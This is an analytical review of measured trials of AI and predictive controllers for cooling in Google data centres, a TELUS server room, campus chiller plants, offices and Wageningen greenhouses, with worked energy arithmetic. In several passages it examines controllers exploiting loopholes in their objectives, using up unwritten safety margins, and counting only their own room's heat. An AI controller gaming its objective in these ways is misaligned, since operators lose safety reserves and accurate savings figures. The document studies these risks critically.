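In 2016 Google and DeepMind announced a stronger system. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes one group of neural networks that predicted future power usage effectiveness (PUE) and two more groups that predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system used the temperature and pressure predictions to check that its recommendations would keep the site within its operating limits. This check would rule out switching off the cooling, provided the temperature predictions were right.

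The 40 percent in the title refers to cooling energy only. Evans and Gao equate it to 15 percent of all the energy used on top of computing. At Google's average PUE of 1.12, that would be 1.6 percent of the building's electricity. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Jonathan Koomey, an independent expert on data-centre energy, put cooling's share higher, at about 10 percent of a centre's energy, which would make the saving 4 percent. He thought that applying machine learning to the computing itself could save ten times as much.

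The published evidence is a graph of one day, which Google chose and Evans and Gao call typical. PUE drops sharply when the operators start following the recommendations and jumps back up when they stop. Switching a system on and off at one site is a better test than comparing different years, because the building and equipment stay the same.

Data-centre operators at Google found that carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort, and Google then let the software send its commands directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the software read thousands of sensors, chose new settings every five minutes and had eight safety mechanisms. Google deliberately gave it narrower limits than the earlier system, which reduced the possible savings.

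Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the sites' performance before the controller grew from 12 to about 30 percent. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of training data. The weather may also have contributed. Their graph shows a running average that starts in September 2017 and later includes its first winter. They do not say how they corrected for the season.

### Why the surprising settings saved energy

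Google staff named three settings that had surprised them. One was to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of running a few hard. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so two 37 kW tower fans at full speed draw 74 kW, while three at two-thirds speed move the same amount of air for 33 kW. Running more machines does not always save power. Gao's white paper shows PUE rising as more chillers run, because a chiller is less efficient at low load.

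In a 2018 Trellis article, *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao includes load-spreading among the ideas that had not occurred to the engineers. Yet four years earlier, his own white paper had used the same cubic law to explain why running more towers at lower speed uses less power. At least for towers, the operators may have been surprised, but Gao already had the explanation. The result was a discovery in the sense that the owner welcomed it, but it was not new knowledge about cooling.

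Gao also told Trellis that the system had reduced the flow of water that carries heat away, where conventional practice was to increase it. The heat that water carries is

$$Q=\dot m\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $\dot m$ is the mass of water flowing per second, $c$ its specific heat and $\Delta T$ how much it warms on the way. A slower flow can carry the same heat if the water warms more. Pump power, like fan power, falls roughly with the cube of the flow, but warmer condenser water makes the compressor work harder. Suppose the pump draws 30 kW at full flow, the water warms by 5 °C, and each further degree costs the compressor 3.75 kW:

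| Flow (% of full) | Water warms by (°C) | Pump (kW) | Extra compressor power (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Reducing the flow by a fifth saves a third of this power, but reducing it to 40 percent saves nothing. A controller that counted only pump energy would keep reducing the flow, exploiting a loophole in its objective. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) includes the compressor's energy as well as the pump's, so Google's controller seems to have discovered a real saving.

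The third surprise Gamble and Gao report is that of Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, who was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make "colder than normal water". They do not explain which machines then used less electricity, but the savings may have come from the compressors and pumps. The wet-bulb temperature is low in winter, so a cooling tower can make colder water for little extra fan power. This water either reduces the compressor's work or makes free cooling possible. It also absorbs the same heat at a lower flow, which reduces the energy needed for pumping.

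Gao's 2014 test had the opposite result: warmer water saved energy when only the towers were running. Both results can be right because the best temperature depends on which machines are on. An operator who read Fuenffinger's remark as a fixed rule to make colder water in winter could waste energy on days when no chiller is needed.

Very cold water also makes a cooling tower more likely to ice up. Gao's white paper describes Google switching to dry coolers, which use more energy, when ice was a serious risk. Gamble and Gao do not say how cold the controller was allowed to make the water. If its limits accounted for ice, the controller had discovered a new way to save energy. Otherwise, it may have been saving energy by reducing an unwritten safety margin against icing.

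### Gao's recollection of the first trial

Gao gave another account in a later podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. By then he was chief executive of Phaidra, a company he had co-founded to sell this kind of control. He recalled reading recommendations with the plant operators at a Google site in Iowa. Gao had helped design the cooling system and was supposed to be the expert on it, but the recommendations seemed plainly wrong to him and the operators. "It learned the wrong thing," they thought. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use fell sharply.

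He called the result "pure gain" because the system had stayed within the operators' existing limits on temperature, minimum pump speed and how quickly chillers could start and stop. But a controller can stay within every limit and still use up the margin operators used to leave, so the plant may have had less in reserve.

Gao does not say which settings the group doubted, so nobody can check the physics. The drop in energy use suggests a discovery, but a setting could cause problems that an energy meter does not detect, such as extra pump wear that might take months to appear.

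The podcast's summary also credits his team with "40% energy savings in data centers". The 2016 announcement claimed a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy, so the summary overstates the saving at least tenfold.

### The TELUS server room

The TELUS case is much smaller. *A TELUS AI agent approached sustainability like a chess game* (Woods, 2021) describes a room with one server and one cooling unit. Woods wrote it for the Vector Institute, the Canadian research centre whose programme included the pilot. TELUS had a public target of halving its energy intensity by 2030.

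The cooling unit could run a compressor or, more cheaply, blow in outdoor air, which TELUS called free cooling. A reinforcement-learning controller received the day's weather forecast and, every minute, the room temperature. It then chose the compressor, free cooling or neither. In a simulator, it cut energy use by 2 to 15 percent, but two of its behaviours surprised the team.

The controller let the room warm almost to its limit and held it there with short bursts of cooling. The unit's standard program would have cooled the room by four degrees each time it neared the limit. The server gives off about the same heat either way, so the saving must come from how that heat leaves the room. In a warmer room, each cubic metre of cool outdoor air carries away more heat, more heat escapes through the walls in cool weather, and the compressor runs more efficiently.

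According to Woods, the four-degree buffer existed to cover the full range of outdoor temperatures. A controller with a forecast and a new reading every minute can work with a much smaller buffer, but the buffer also gives people time to react when the cooling fails. If the equipment gives off 5 kW and it takes 0.5 kWh to warm the room and its contents by one degree, the room warms by a degree every six minutes once the cooling stops. A room four degrees below the limit would reach it in 24 minutes, compared with six minutes for a room one degree below. The standard program did not always provide the full 24 minutes, because it let the room warm up again between cooling cycles, but on average it left about twice as much time as a controller that stays one degree below the limit.

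Woods argues that the controller is within the rules whether the room is four degrees below the limit or one. That is true if the thermometer is accurate and the cooling unit works. But running the room closer to the limit leaves less time to react if something fails. This way of running the room is a discovery if TELUS understood and accepted that risk, but a loophole if whoever set the limit was counting on the buffer.

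The team did not understand the controller's other behaviour at first. It started free cooling at about five in the morning, when the outside air was near its coldest, and ran it continuously until mid-afternoon. The forecast was for a hot afternoon, and a room that starts the day colder can go longer before it needs the compressor. In the same imaginary room, cooling everything by an extra six degrees lets it absorb 3 kWh of heat, which is what the equipment gives off in 36 minutes. If the compressor needs 1 kWh of electricity to remove that heat, the early start saves electricity as long as the fan uses less than 1 kWh extra.

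The TELUS controller discovered a strategy that engineers know as precooling. The RL controller in the simulated Brisbane office did much the same when it cooled the building's structure before electricity became expensive. The strategy surprised the TELUS team because standard programs for such units ignore the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, precooling mainly wastes some fan energy. Outdoor air can also bring in moisture and dust, which are bad for servers, and Woods does not mention a limit on either.

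Both behaviours first appeared in the simulator. Two months later, the team let the controller run the real cooling unit. Woods reports that this test validated the simulated results, but gives no energy figures, temperatures or duration. The 2 to 15 percent saving therefore comes from simulation, and the real test is mainly evidence that the controller could operate actual equipment.

### Current use, and the failures nobody has counted

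Google still appears to use AI in its cooling, although recent statements are vague. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in December 2025 that AI in the company's control systems monitors thermodynamic exchanges, according to Fortune (2025), but this does not necessarily mean that AI controls the cooling. Latitude Media describes Google as using AI models to fine-tune cooling systems, but its sister company makes a podcast with Google. Google Cloud gives a fleet-wide average PUE of 1.09, down from 1.12 in 2013. Overhead energy therefore fell by a quarter relative to computing energy, but newer buildings and equipment could account for much of the drop. It is unclear how many sites an optimiser now controls or how much energy it saves there.

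Gao told Sequoia Capital that Phaidra was running data centres autonomously for customers outside Google. He said the drug company Merck had reported a 16 percent energy saving when it first tried the system at one chiller plant. He advised customers not to read too much into early figures, because nobody can predict the savings.

We can't tell from these accounts how often an unexpected action turns out well. A controller that chooses new settings every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year at each site. Google's staff have described three kinds of unexpected action that worked, but they have not published how many strange recommendations the operators rejected, or how many they tried and then reversed. Companies also have more reason to announce a saving than a failed trial, particularly when they regard the method as a competitive advantage.

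Errors are probably the most under-reported kind of unexpected action. Gao said in the same interview that he could list a hundred ways data from critical cooling systems can break. His 2014 white paper describes one: Google's sites had installed gas meters that counted in different units. Staff noticed only because the measured PUE was well above the model's prediction. A controller that relied on such a meter could have chosen poor settings for months while its own figures looked normal.

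Outsiders cannot fill the gap from public incident reports. Google had to shut down a London data centre in July 2022 when cooling systems failed in record heat, and its incident report did not explain why they failed, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. This omission is no reason to blame an optimiser, but readers could not have told from the report whether one had contributed.

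## Measured trials in working buildings and data centres

In a measured trial, researchers run an optimising controller and a conventional one on the same equipment and adjust for differences in weather and load. These trials are better evidence of savings than operators' accounts, which rarely show what the plant would have used under its old controls. Some trials also record unexpected actions in enough detail for an engineer to find the cause.

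### Alternate days at two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues tested their RL controller at a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the RL controller alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller for three months.

Even when controllers alternate days, the weather can distort the result. Suppose a plant draws 500 kW in cool hours and 800 kW in hot hours, whichever controller runs it. If 60 percent of one controller's hours are cool and only 40 percent of the other's, they average 620 and 680 kW, so the first appears to save 9 percent. The researchers therefore grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each. They also left out the first two hours after every handover,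 when the previous controller's settings still affected the plant.

The reinforcement learning (RL) controller used about 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. The RL controller kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rule-based one did.

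The savings grew during the trial, but the team could not tell whether this was due to more training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to handle the two-hour limit on starting and stopping chillers, so the team wrote fixed rules for how many chillers to run. The 9 and 13 percent savings therefore came from RL and hand-written rules together.

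### Surprises at the chiller plants

Luo and colleagues attribute part of the saving to the RL controller's use of colder condenser water. They base this on a few selected moments with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers, which is weaker evidence than the comparison of alternate days.

However, the savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, which supports this explanation. A cooling tower can make colder water with little energy when the air is cool. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation of the Washington plant. Luo and colleagues suggest another reason for it, which is that a controller has few options when machines run near full capacity.

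Unexpectedly, the early networks often ignored the controller's own commands when predicting energy use. The team found this by testing them against known relationships in the plant. For example, in the recorded data, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. If the team altered a recorded moment from two chillers to one, a network that had learned this relationship would predict lower energy use at 200 tons and higher energy use at 800 tons.

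The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\overline{\left|\hat\Delta_r-\Delta_r\right|}}{n_r}$$

Here $R$ is the set of relationships, $\hat\Delta_r$ is the predicted change, $\Delta_r$ is the expected change and $n_r$ is a scaling factor. The bar marks an average over many recorded moments. This score became the main criterion for whether a new model could run the plant.

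To improve it, the team cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and used different sets of inputs for different predictions, even though this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The networks still did not capture the effect of the condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power. If the fixed rules always start a second pump together with a second chiller, nobody can tell from the records how much of the extra power goes to the pump. The team solved the problem by discarding the rule-based controller's records and training only on the RL controller's, although there were only about a tenth as many.

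These tests cover only effects that engineers already know about, so a model can pass them all and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings. A model might also score worse because it had correctly learned something new about the plant.

The third surprise was that the controller sometimes had no permitted action. The facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Limits that are sensible separately can conflict. Suppose one rule lets a setpoint move by at most 1 °F per step, and another requires it to be at least 3 °F below the temperature of the returning water. If the setpoint is 44 °F and the returning water drops to 45 °F, the next setpoint must be at least 43 °F under the first rule and at most 42 °F under the second. When the real limits conflicted, the rule-based controller took over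 until the team had found and fixed the conflict.

The team also noticed that the rule-based controller was taking actions that the RL controller's limits prohibited, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits. This is reasonable if the limits were a drafting mistake, but an optimiser will take a permitted action whenever it saves energy, possibly all day, and that may not be safe even if the rule-based controller can safely take the same action occasionally.

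### The 47 °F setpoint

The RL controller set the chiller above the supply limit, which Luo and colleagues list as an improvement. The limit was 45 °F at the supply thermometer, the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher, and the controller commanded 47 °F.

Let $T$ be the true water temperature, and let $b_c$ and $b_s$ be the errors of the chiller's thermometer and the supply thermometer. Assume the water has the same temperature at both. The local loop adjusts the chiller until its own thermometer shows 47 °F, so

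$$T+b_c=47,\qquad b_c-b_s=2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad T+b_s=45,\quad T=47-b_c.$$

The records reveal the difference between the two errors but not the size of either. The following cases all fit them.

| Error of chiller thermometer (°F) | Error of supply thermometer (°F) | True water temperature (°F) | Compared with the 45 °F limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 44 | 1 below |
| +2 | 0 | 45 | at the limit |
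| +1 | −1 | 46 | 1 above |
| 0 | −2 | 47 | 2 above |

In every row, the chiller's thermometer shows 47 °F and the supply thermometer shows 45 °F. The command is correct and saves energy if only the chiller's thermometer is wrong, but if only the supply thermometer is wrong, the water is 2 °F too warm and no alarm sounds. Both cases produce identical data, so a year of readings can't distinguish them any better than an hour of readings can.

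Somebody has to add other information, such as a measurement of the water with a calibrated thermometer. Comparing several chillers can also help. If three chillers with separately calibrated thermometers each read 2 °F above the supply thermometer when running alone, one faulty supply thermometer is a simpler explanation than three faulty chiller thermometers. Luo and colleagues show that recalibrating the chillers' thermometers once made their readings jump, which suggests that the thermometers had drifted. This makes the favourable explanation more plausible but does not confirm it for the 47 °F case.

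Repairing the chiller's faulty thermometer could also cause a violation, because a command of 47 °F would then produce water at 47 °F, 2 °F above the limit. The controller retrained every day on all its records, but each day added only about 300 records to the roughly 10,000 collected in a month, so its predictions might reflect the old offset for some time after the repair.

A designer could prevent the worst case with an action constraint that caps the chiller's setpoint at 45 °F. The water would then stay within the limit unless the chiller's thermometer read too low. But if the thermometer reads 2 °F too high, the plant makes water at 43 °F and wastes energy.

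### An office under predictive control

Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, describe one of the longest-running trials. Between 2020 and 2025 they repeatedly tested a model predictive controller on two floors of an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The floors cover about 6,000 square metres, and four rooftop units cool them by blowing air beneath a raised floor. The controller planned 24 hours ahead and ran the system for 104 days in total.

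In autumn 2020 the team alternated weeks of MPC with weeks of rule-based control, and MPC used about 40 percent less energy. In tests across four seasons in 2023 and 2024, this time with electricity prices that changed every hour, it used 45 percent less. The researchers estimate it would have cut annual costs by 61 percent at those prices.

The 40 percent saving partly reflects a poor baseline. In 2020 the fans ran at nearly the same speed all year, whether or not anyone was in the building. After seeing the MPC results, the facilities team added occupancy schedules and better fan control to the fixed rules. MPC still saved 45 percent against the improved rules, so the poor baseline probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. The two figures come from different seasons and objectives, so they do not show that the advantage grew.

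During the 2023–24 tests, a nearby wildfire led operators to close the outside-air dampers completely. The MPC controller malfunctioned because its model still assumed that outside air was available, an error that replanning could not correct. The researchers added a wildfire mode that sets both the minimum and maximum outside air to zero.

Three compressors failed before the spring 2025 tests, leaving one rooftop unit with no mechanical cooling and another with half. On 24 March, a warm day, the controller commanded the broken compressors to run at full speed, and the rooms were still warm that evening. The researchers then set the model's cooling limits to 0 percent for the first unit and 50 percent for the second. Overnight the controller drew in cold outside air until some rooms were too cold, but the building was more comfortable in the middle of the next day.

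The controller ran the fans and cooled the office early to store cold in the building, because it could not produce enough later. An employee who arrived then might have reported a fault. Zanetti and colleagues present this as an example of the controller's "automated robustness", but until the researchers noticed the failure and changed the limits themselves, the controller followed a plan that the equipment could not carry out.

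In the summer 2025 test, the team left the controller unattended most of the time, and energy use fell further. This was partly because the weather was mild and partly because the comfort limits had slightly less weight in the objective than in earlier tests. Nobody had adjusted that weight for the new prices. No occupants complained, but part of the saving may have come from a looser standard of comfort.

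The team's breakdown of its work adds up to 354 person-days, much of it spent collecting data and making the software more reliable. Monitoring the controller while it ran also took considerable effort, particularly in the early tests. The results therefore do not show how well the same program would perform in a building without such a team.

### Fans and water valves in server rooms

Google tested MPC on a server floor several years before the trials with Trane. The floor's air-handling units used chilled water to cool air, then blew it toward the front of the servers. Each unit had a fan, a water valve and its own local controller. The local controllers sometimes settled into a state where some units did little while others ran at full capacity. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a single controller that chose the settings of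 all the units together every 30 seconds.

The researchers trained the first model on data from three hours in which they varied the fans and valves at random, within safe limits. They trained a second model on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data. In comparable conditions, the controller using the second model cost 7 percent more to run. In those records, the local controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it, so a model could predict the air temperature without learning what the valves do. Luo and colleagues later had much the same problem with records from rule-based control.

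With the same temperature targets as the local controllers, MPC cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 6 percent. When it controlled the temperature in front of the servers directly, the saving was about 9 percent. But cooling cost less under the local controllers when the servers were less busy and the incoming water was cold. The researchers ran each version of MPC for only about a day and note that a precise figure would need longer tests.

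Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a cooling controller on ordinary records, without experimenting on the plant. The records covered 15 to 20 months in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. To make better use of this data, they built into the model which air-cooling units affect which sensors. They also trained one network to predict how the room changes over a time step and another to predict the same change backwards, and penalized disagreement between the two. A further penalty kept the controller's actions close to those in the records.

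The controller ran for over 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking the temperature limit. The data centre's operator first let it control four of the 10 or 11 units in each room, then six, then all of them. It reduced the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 percent compared with the original local controllers.

The measurements cover only the air-cooling units inside the rooms, although the paper describes the saving as one in the data centre's cooling system. In one room, these units used about 4.4 percent as much electricity as the servers before the change and 3.4 percent afterwards. In the other, the figure fell from about 6.0 to 4.9 percent. The saving in each room was about 1 percent of the servers' electricity use. The season may have contributed, because the original controllers' results come from May and the largest savings come from October and November. However,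 separate tests also showed larger savings as the RL controller took over more units.

The controller saved energy by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly wider. By the cubic law for fan power, slowing a fan by 7 percent cuts its power by 20 percent. The change could have moved some of the work to pumps and chillers outside the room, whose energy the trial did not count. The designers had anticipated this and penalized valve opening in the reward. But they chose the weights to give each term a similar average size in the records, so the weight on valve opening did not reflect the energy it actually used.

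Zhan and colleagues checked for such a shift by comparing the water system before and after the controller took over. Pump speed and incoming water temperature hardly changed. This is reassuring, since the servers still give off the same amount of heat. But if the pumps also serve other rooms, one room's effect could be too small to see. Measuring pump and chiller power would have been a more direct check.

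The researchers also built a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit of 22 °C. Two other RL methods they tried there, CCA and CQL, kept energy use low but let the air exceed the limit. The researchers ran the comparison in a test room because the operator of a production data centre would not have accepted such breaches. The published trials in production rooms therefore include only the method that the researchers already considered safe enough.

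### Heat from the room next door

A trial can also give a wrong estimate of savings when the controller runs only part of a building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) analyses the effect of heat passing between a controlled room and neighbouring rooms.

In one example, a room loses 45 watts to the outdoors for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. It also exchanges 90 watts with the rest of the building for every degree of difference between them. If a controller lowers the room's temperature by one degree in winter, the room needs 135 watts less heating. But the rest of the building loses another 90 watts to the room and needs that much more heating. The building as a whole saves only 45 watts, one-third of what a meter for the controlled room would show.

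With steady prices that are the same throughout the building, the overestimate as a share of the true saving is

$$e=\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ describes how easily heat passes between the room and the rest of the building, and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it passes outdoors. Here $e$ is 90/45, or 200 percent. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the entire saving is fictitious.

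Khabbazi and Kircher simulated this building during five very cold days in Indiana. Heating the controlled room cost $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18 percent, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more. The net saving was $0.62, or 1.5 percent of the total heating cost.

Heat from neighbouring rooms is a loophole as well as a measurement problem. The simulated controller's objective counted only the heating delivered to its own room, not heat from next door. A controller that plans well will use that uncounted heat even though nobody intended it to. Khabbazi and Kircher considered 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the controller managed less than a whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring areas when reporting savings.

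In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) tested the RL algorithm Soft Actor-Critic in a 23-square-metre office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, that was cooled by water pipes in its ceiling. They trained it in a simple simulation, then used it to control the pipes' supply valve for most of July and August 2023. Compared with rule-based control, it reduced temperature violations by 68 percent while using about the same amount of energy on average.

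The controller was supposed to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C. On the three days the researchers show in detail, it held the temperature close to 24 °C, as expected of an energy-saving controller with a fixed comfort range. The ceiling could not remove heat fast enough on hot afternoons, so the temperature sometimes rose about half a degree above the limit.

On 16 August, somebody opened the door to a neighbouring room at about 22 °C. The office cooled quickly, and the controller closed its valve. This was sensible for the office, but heat had moved into the next room, where any cooling equipment would have had to remove it. Heat also passes through the wall when the door is closed. These heat flows could have made the RL controller look better or worse, depending on which of the two controllers kept the office cooler on average.

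The 68 percent is also statistically uncertain. The rule-based controller ran for only six days in June, so one unusual day could change the result considerably. Silvestri and colleagues corrected for the weather by multiplying each day's violations and cooling by the average sunshine divided by that day's sunshine, and by a similar factor for outdoor temperature. The sunshine factor doubled the figures for a day with half the average sunshine, although people and computers give off just as much heat when it is cloudy.

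### When the equipment differs from the training model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings* (2020), Prakash, Touzani and colleagues tested three common assumptions about training a controller in simulation. Their controller managed the air supply and a battery in a one-room test building with solar panels at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Electricity was much more expensive from 16:00 to 21:00, and the controller's goal was to keep costs low without making the room uncomfortable.

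The researchers trained two controllers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and gave both the same live measurements. Their setpoints for the supply air differed by 4.3 °C on average, although the first assumption was that the starting numbers would hardly matter after enough training. An operator who asks why a controller set the supply air so warm may be looking for a reason that does not exist, because another training run could have produced a quite different setting.

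A small inaccuracy in the training data may have done more harm than assumed. A controller trained with uncalibrated figures for fan power, which was typically only 8.5 percent of the building's load, kept the airflow at its minimum all day. Its air-temperature setpoints differed by 3.9 °C on average from those of a controller trained on calibrated data. But changing only the starting numbers made a slightly larger difference, so the fan data may not have caused all of it.

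The third assumption was that equipment does what the controller commands. The controller had trained with a simulated battery that followed every command exactly, but the real battery did not always charge or discharge at the requested rate. Over 24 hours, energy costs with the real battery were more than double those with the simulated one. One day is too short to estimate the usual extra cost, but the result shows that this mistaken assumption can be expensive even when the controller's software works correctly.

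Other evidence suggests that a simulation doesn't need to be very accurate for simple tasks. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, describes RL controllers trained on four models of the same house. The models' heat-loss rates differed by about 30 percent, yet all the controllers kept the real house within 1 °C of the setpoint, using different strategies.

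The two results are compatible. Holding a steady temperature gives the controller frequent feedback, so it can add heat whenever the room gets too cold. To save money with a battery, the controller must know hours in advance how much electricity will be available at 16:00, and a battery that has charged too slowly cannot catch up once the expensive period begins. The Columbia researchers say that accuracy may matter more for shifting energy use in response to prices.

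Reports of outright failure are less common. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* describes an RL controller that kept a test facility comfortable in some situations but not in others. A later simulation suggested that a different algorithm, better suited to settings that vary continuously, such as temperature and airflow, would have been more stable.

### Average savings and rare events

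Even average savings can be hard to measure in a short trial. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC and RL for a month each and compared both with a constant setpoint. MPC saved 18.1 percent of the heat pump's energy (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9 percent), and RL saved 20.9 percent (2.6 to 38.3 percent). Both probably saved energy, but the intervals are too wide to tell which saved more. Some of RL's saving came from keeping the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

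Rare events are much harder to study. If something has a probability $p$ of happening on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance that it does not happen in $n$ days is $(1-p)^n$. A trial with no such event can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Zhan and colleagues completed 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, without a violation. On that evidence alone, the true rate could still be as high as one violation a month. A failure that happens once a year on average would have an 80 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of that length. Days in the same season resemble one another, so the trial is even weaker evidence about conditions it did not include.

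Researchers remove some unusual periods before they calculate savings. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover. Silvestri and colleagues excluded days on which the controller lost its connection for 2.5 hours or more, as well as a period when the ventilation was off. Lazic and colleagues limited their comparison with the local controllers to data in which temperature and pressure were close to their targets, about three-quarters of the total. These exclusions make the average comparison fairer, but they also remove periods when a controller is more likely to do something unexpected.

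Longer trials are uncommon. According to Zanetti and colleagues, only 17 of 2,892 studies tested advanced control for more than 30 days in large, occupied commercial buildings. Their own project ran into a wildfire and three failed compressors largely because it lasted five years. If it had ended after the first 31 days of MPC in 2020, they would have reported a 40 percent saving and neither problem.

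## Greenhouse growing trials

A greenhouse controller's main result is a harvest that comes weeks or months later, whereas engineers can judge an office's controller on the same day by its energy meter and thermometers. The best-known greenhouse trials are four competitions held by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, where outside teams used their algorithms to grow real crops. A greenhouse company in Ontario has since tried a similar controller in commercial production.

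### What three hours of lamplight do

In the tomato compartments that Hemming and colleagues describe, six 1,000-watt sodium lamps hang over 96 square metres. If a controller left them on for three extra hours on a winter evening, they would use 18 kWh, which would cost €1.44 at the competition's daytime price and half as much after 11 p.m.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat in the greenhouse. If a third of it evaporates water from the leaves, the other 12 kWh warms the compartment and saves €0.36 of heat from the pipes. The leaves give off about 90 grams of water per square metre. A five-metre column of air at 20 °C could not hold that much even if it started completely dry, so the water has to condense on the glass or leave through the roof vents.

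If the vents remove all of this moisture, and each cubic metre of air holds 14 grams of vapour indoors and 5 grams outdoors, the greenhouse must exchange about ten cubic metres of air per square metre of floor. Heating the incoming air takes 5 kWh, two-fifths of the heat the lamps supplied. The outgoing air also carries away carbon dioxide, which growers add to speed up photosynthesis. At 800 ppm indoors, the loss is about 7 grams per square metre, which takes half an hour to replace with the supply at full capacity. The controller could close the energy screen to keep more heat in, but the screen also traps moisture and, by day, blocks sunlight.

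Whether extra lamplight pays for itself depends on the age of the crop. In a simulation by Hemming and colleagues, 14 extra hours of lamplight in one week raised profit by about €0.10 per square metre in February and March, or roughly €2 for three hours of light in one compartment. The same 14 hours lowered profit just after planting in December, because young plants make more sugar than they can use, and again in late spring, when sun is plentiful and tomatoes are cheap. An operator who sees the lamps on at 10 p.m. therefore cannot tell from the climate readings alone whether the controller made a good decision.

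### The competition and its simulator

*Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020) describes the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. From August to December 2018, five teams each grew cucumbers remotely in a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment, and three commercial growers ran a sixth compartment as a reference. Greenhouse staff pruned and harvested on the teams' instructions. Net profit made up 50% of a team's score, its use of energy, water and other resources 20%, and a jury's opinion of its algorithm 30%.

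Later editions changed the crop and also the reference, so the results do not form a series.

| Edition | Crop | Who or what ran the reference | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | Three commercial growers | 1 of 5 |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | Dutch growers | 5 of 5 |
| 2022 | Lettuce | An algorithm from Wageningen's own researchers | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | Growers using results from an autonomous cucumber project | 3 of 5 |

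Teams had to do well in a simulated greenhouse before they could use a real one. In 2024, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Fourth Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge started*, 23 teams entered and the best five went on to grow plants.

Wageningen's simulator combines two models. KASPRO computes the indoor climate from the weather and the control settings. INTKAM then calculates hour by hour how much sugar the plants make through photosynthesis, subtracts what they burn to stay alive, and divides the rest among roots, stems, leaves and fruit. The combined model assumes that the plants always have enough water and nutrients and never have pests or disease. A controller trained only in this simulator therefore cannot learn that humid air or crowded plants can lead to mould.

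In a second paper, *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence*, Elings, Righini and colleagues (2020) compared the simulator's yields with the 2018 harvests. The simulator gave 34.5 kg per square metre for the growers' compartment, where the real harvest was 34.6 kg, but it overestimated the harvests of the four algorithm-run compartments in the comparison by 5 to 9 percent. The teams had received training data from the same two models, so their algorithms may have favoured settings for which the models overestimate yield, as optimisers tend to do. With only four compartments, the pattern could also be chance, or the models could fit the growers' style of cultivation better.

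### Cucumbers, 2018

The winning team, Sonoma, gave its plants much more lamplight than the growers did, with high temperatures at the start and increasing carbon dioxide over the season. Per kilogram of cucumbers, it used 19 percent more electricity than the growers but 22 percent less heat, as would be expected if the lamps supplied some of the heat that otherwise came from the heating pipes. Its net profit was 17 percent higher than the growers'.

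The heavy use of light was largely the team's decision. According to Hemming and colleagues, the team found that more light brought a bigger harvest, then focused its algorithms on getting as much light as temperature and carbon dioxide allowed. Software probably helped the team find that link, since Elings and colleagues report that every team's algorithms ranked light and carbon dioxide as the most important factors in production. Growers would expect that ranking, but their own compartment got little lamplight in the early weeks.

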